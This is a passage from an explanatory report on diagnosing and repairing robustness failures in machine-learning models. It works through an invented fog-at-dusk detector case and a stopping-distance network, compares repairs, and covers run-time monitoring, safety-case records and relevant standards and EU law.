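Adding the real images lowers the error rate by 16 points, or by 14 if the noise-altered copies are already in the data. Adding the copies lowers it by 5 points, or by 3 if the real images are already there. The real images therefore account for 74% to 84% of the total 19-point improvement, depending on which set is added first.

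Together with the low count and the large share of persistent failures, this suggests that the main cause is a coverage gap and that sensitivity contributes less. The 168 persistent failures are 16.8% of the test images, close to the 16 points that the real images removed. But the real images may have corrected different failures, so the team should check which images each repair corrected.

The comparison also depends on which images the team copied and altered with noise. If it picked them at random, only about one of the 2,000 copies will show fog at dusk. If it instead made 50 copies of each of the 40 foggy images, it also gave fog at dusk about 50 times as much weight in training. A lower error rate might then come from the extra weight rather than the noise.

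Real images taken in poor light contain sensor noise, so the 2,000 real images may also have made the detector less sensitive to noise. Adding more data of any kind can also help, and the team could measure that effect by retraining another version with 2,000 extra images from clear days.

**Repeated runs** are necessary because the result depends partly on the random seed. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers, accuracy on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. If the detector varies as much in fog at dusk, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The 16-point improvement would stand out, but the 5-point improvement could easily be luck. With five runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.5 points, and the 5-point improvement becomes convincing. Confirming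 the 3-point difference between 8% and 5% would take about ten runs of each version.

The team needs **fresh test data** to measure the final error rate, because it has studied the 1,000 test images closely and chosen its repairs based on them. Those images have in effect become development data. The new test images should also come from different drives than the new training images. If both sets came from the same foggy evening, many images would show the same signs from almost the same position, and the 8% would be too optimistic.

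This is awkward if the failures first appear in the verification data, which the developers are not supposed to see. The verification team can report only that the detector is weak in fog at dusk, and keep the images to itself. The developers can then collect their own examples.

### Failures at isolated points

Failures can also occur at scattered points in a range that the model otherwise handles well. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. Testers try evenly spaced values of all three variables, and the network is safe at all but three points. Hawkins and colleagues recommend gathering more verification data around those points to identify exactly which conditions are unsafe.

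Unlike the fog detector, which failed on nearly a quarter of images from one recognisable condition, this network is right for inputs on both sides of each failure. A broad coverage gap is therefore unlikely. Sensitivity is more plausible, perhaps because the network has memorised a wrong measurement. The network has only three inputs, so the developers can check this by looking up every development example near each failure.

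The location of the failures also matters. Actual stopping distance can change sharply around 0°C because wet roads freeze. If all three failures are near freezing, the development data may lack icy roads. Evenly spaced tests could easily make such a gap look like a few isolated failures.

There may be many more than three unsafe regions even if only three test points fail. Suppose the testers tried 20 values of each input, which gives a grid of 8,000 combinations. If each unsafe region is a hundredth of the size of the space around one test point, the grid has a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting any given region, so three hits would suggest about 300 regions. An unsafe region can also be fairly large. If the test temperatures are 2°C apart and the network fails at 4°C but is safe at 2°C and 6°C, the unsafe range could be almost 4°C wide.

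Formal verification is realistic here because the network has three inputs instead of millions. Hawkins and colleagues cite other researchers who used it to check the alerts of a small collision-avoidance network for aircraft. For the stopping-distance network, a program could try to prove that a small change in the weather never changes the prediction by more than a chosen amount. Developers could use any counterexamples to decide where to add data or a larger safety margin.

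### Which repair for which cause?

Each repair suits some causes better than others and can do harm elsewhere. The table gives a measured example of each of four repairs.

| Repair | Best suited to | Measured effect | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better labels | Wrong or inconsistent labels | 30% fewer errors on retinal images (Krause and colleagues) | Takes specialists' time |
| New real data | Coverage gaps | A simulated robot's success on 60 new tasks rose from 0.4% to 54.7% after one demonstration of each task | Four times as many camera-trap images from the same places added only 2.8 points at new places (Beery and colleagues) |
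| Augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing data | Conditions that a program can imitate | Accuracy on one distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6% (Li and colleagues) | Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.8% to 99.2% |
| Adversarial training | Perturbations that somebody chooses to cause errors | About 74% accuracy under attack (Bartoldson and colleagues) | Accuracy in fog fell from 90.4% to 72.7% in a different network (Ford and colleagues) |

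The figures come from different models and tasks, so they do not show which repair works best overall. Even a repair that suits the cause can fail if the new data is poor. Kutasov and colleagues found this when they trained a language model on dilemmas that did not explain the AI's choices.

Augmentation may also help mainly with conditions like those it imitates, as Patch Gaussian did, so the team has to retest the other conditions separately after any repair. If fog at dusk accounts for 0.5% of driving, cutting its error rate from 24% to 5% lowers the overall error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. A new weakness in an equally rare condition would be just as hard to see in the overall rate.

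If a gap is too expensive or dangerous to fill, the developers can **narrow the operating domain** by barring the car from driving itself in fog at dusk. This removes the risk from the detector's failures only if the car recognises those conditions in time and can respond safely. Handing control to an inattentive driver in thick fog may be more dangerous than slowing down and stopping.

A narrower domain therefore usually depends on **run-time monitoring**. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, includes such monitoring among its objectives for autonomous systems. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022) states that a system should tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with its training inputs. ISO/IEC likewise accept that a system can achieve robustness by detecting a disturbance and handing over to an operator. The tests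 must then also measure how reliably the system detects the disturbance.

Suppose a monitor recognises 90% of the frames with fog at dusk, and the unrepaired detector fails on 24% of those frames. If their mistakes are independent, both systems fail on 2.4% of the frames. But if the monitor misses only frames on which the detector also fails, both fail on 10%. A monitor that uses the same camera as the detector is more likely to fail on the same frames, so a separate visibility sensor would be safer.

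Monitoring cannot easily detect isolated failures like the stopping-distance network's, because the inputs look like many others that the network handles well. A better safeguard for that network would be to run it on several slightly different weather readings and use the longest predicted stopping distance.

### What the team has to record

The diagnosis is useful in a safety case only if other people can check it. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a series of records on data, development and verification. For fog at dusk, they might contain the following:

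| Record | Possible entry for fog at dusk |
|---|---|
| Data requirements | The minimum number of images and separate drives |
| Data generation log | When and where the team recorded the 2,000 new images, and how it made the noise-altered copies |
| Data validation results | The increase from 40 images to 2,040, and a reason for accepting any remaining gaps |
| Model development log | The repairs the team tried, the random seeds, and why it chose the final version |
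| Internal test results | The error rate before and after each repair, with the variation between runs |
| Verification log | Which tests the verification team ran and why, and how it kept its images from the developers |
| Verification results | The error rate on fresh images for each combination of fog and light |

Recording the failed repairs also helps. If a team logs only that it added images and the error rate fell to 5%, a later team can't tell whether the real images or the noise-altered copies reduced the errors.

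The records should describe the tests, because the meaning of "robustness" varies between documents. ISO/IEC uses it to include how a system copes with rare events inside its intended domain. The fog failures would therefore count as a robustness problem under this usage, even though a lack of images mainly caused them. Galibert and colleagues note that European aviation guidance also uses the word broadly, for changes ranging from unusual cases to adversarial inputs, and that this can differ from the usage in ISO/IEC standards.

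### Standards and law

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in three parts. Part 1 gives an overview of existing methods (ISO/IEC, 2021), Part 2 covers formal methods (ISO/IEC, 2023), and Part 3, the draft that uses minimal pairs, covers statistical methods. Voting on Part 3 closed on 28 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, which then still listed it as under development.

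The draft requires a team to set and justify its pass marks before running the tests. In the invented case, the team might let the error rate in fog at dusk exceed the overall rate by at most three percentage points. The original detector exceeds it by 21 points and fails. With both repairs, it exceeds the original overall rate by two points and passes. If the team chose the limit after seeing the results, it could make almost any detector pass.

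For road vehicles, the closest document is ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence, which ISO published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It covers data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring in use. It complements the older standards on faults in vehicle electronics and on functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation.

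Europe is still preparing detailed rules for AI in aviation. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers how they selected and labelled their data, whether it is representative, and how they verified the model's generalisation and robustness. The agency proposed its first detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that the agency had yet to respond to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, the agency also published a new version of its technical guidance and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

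The European Union's AI Act roughly separates the two causes into different articles. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must reflect the places and conditions in which people will use the system, to the extent that the system's purpose requires. Developers must also identify any data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle.

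These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date applies to many systems that read X-rays.

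The Act does not apply Articles 10 and 15 directly to cars and aircraft, but future rules under the safety laws for those vehicles must take the articles' requirements into account. EASA proposed its specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains both articles.

Neither article sets a minimum number of images or a maximum error rate. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until these exist, developers have to make their own case that 2,040 images of fog at dusk are enough and that an error rate of 5% is acceptable.
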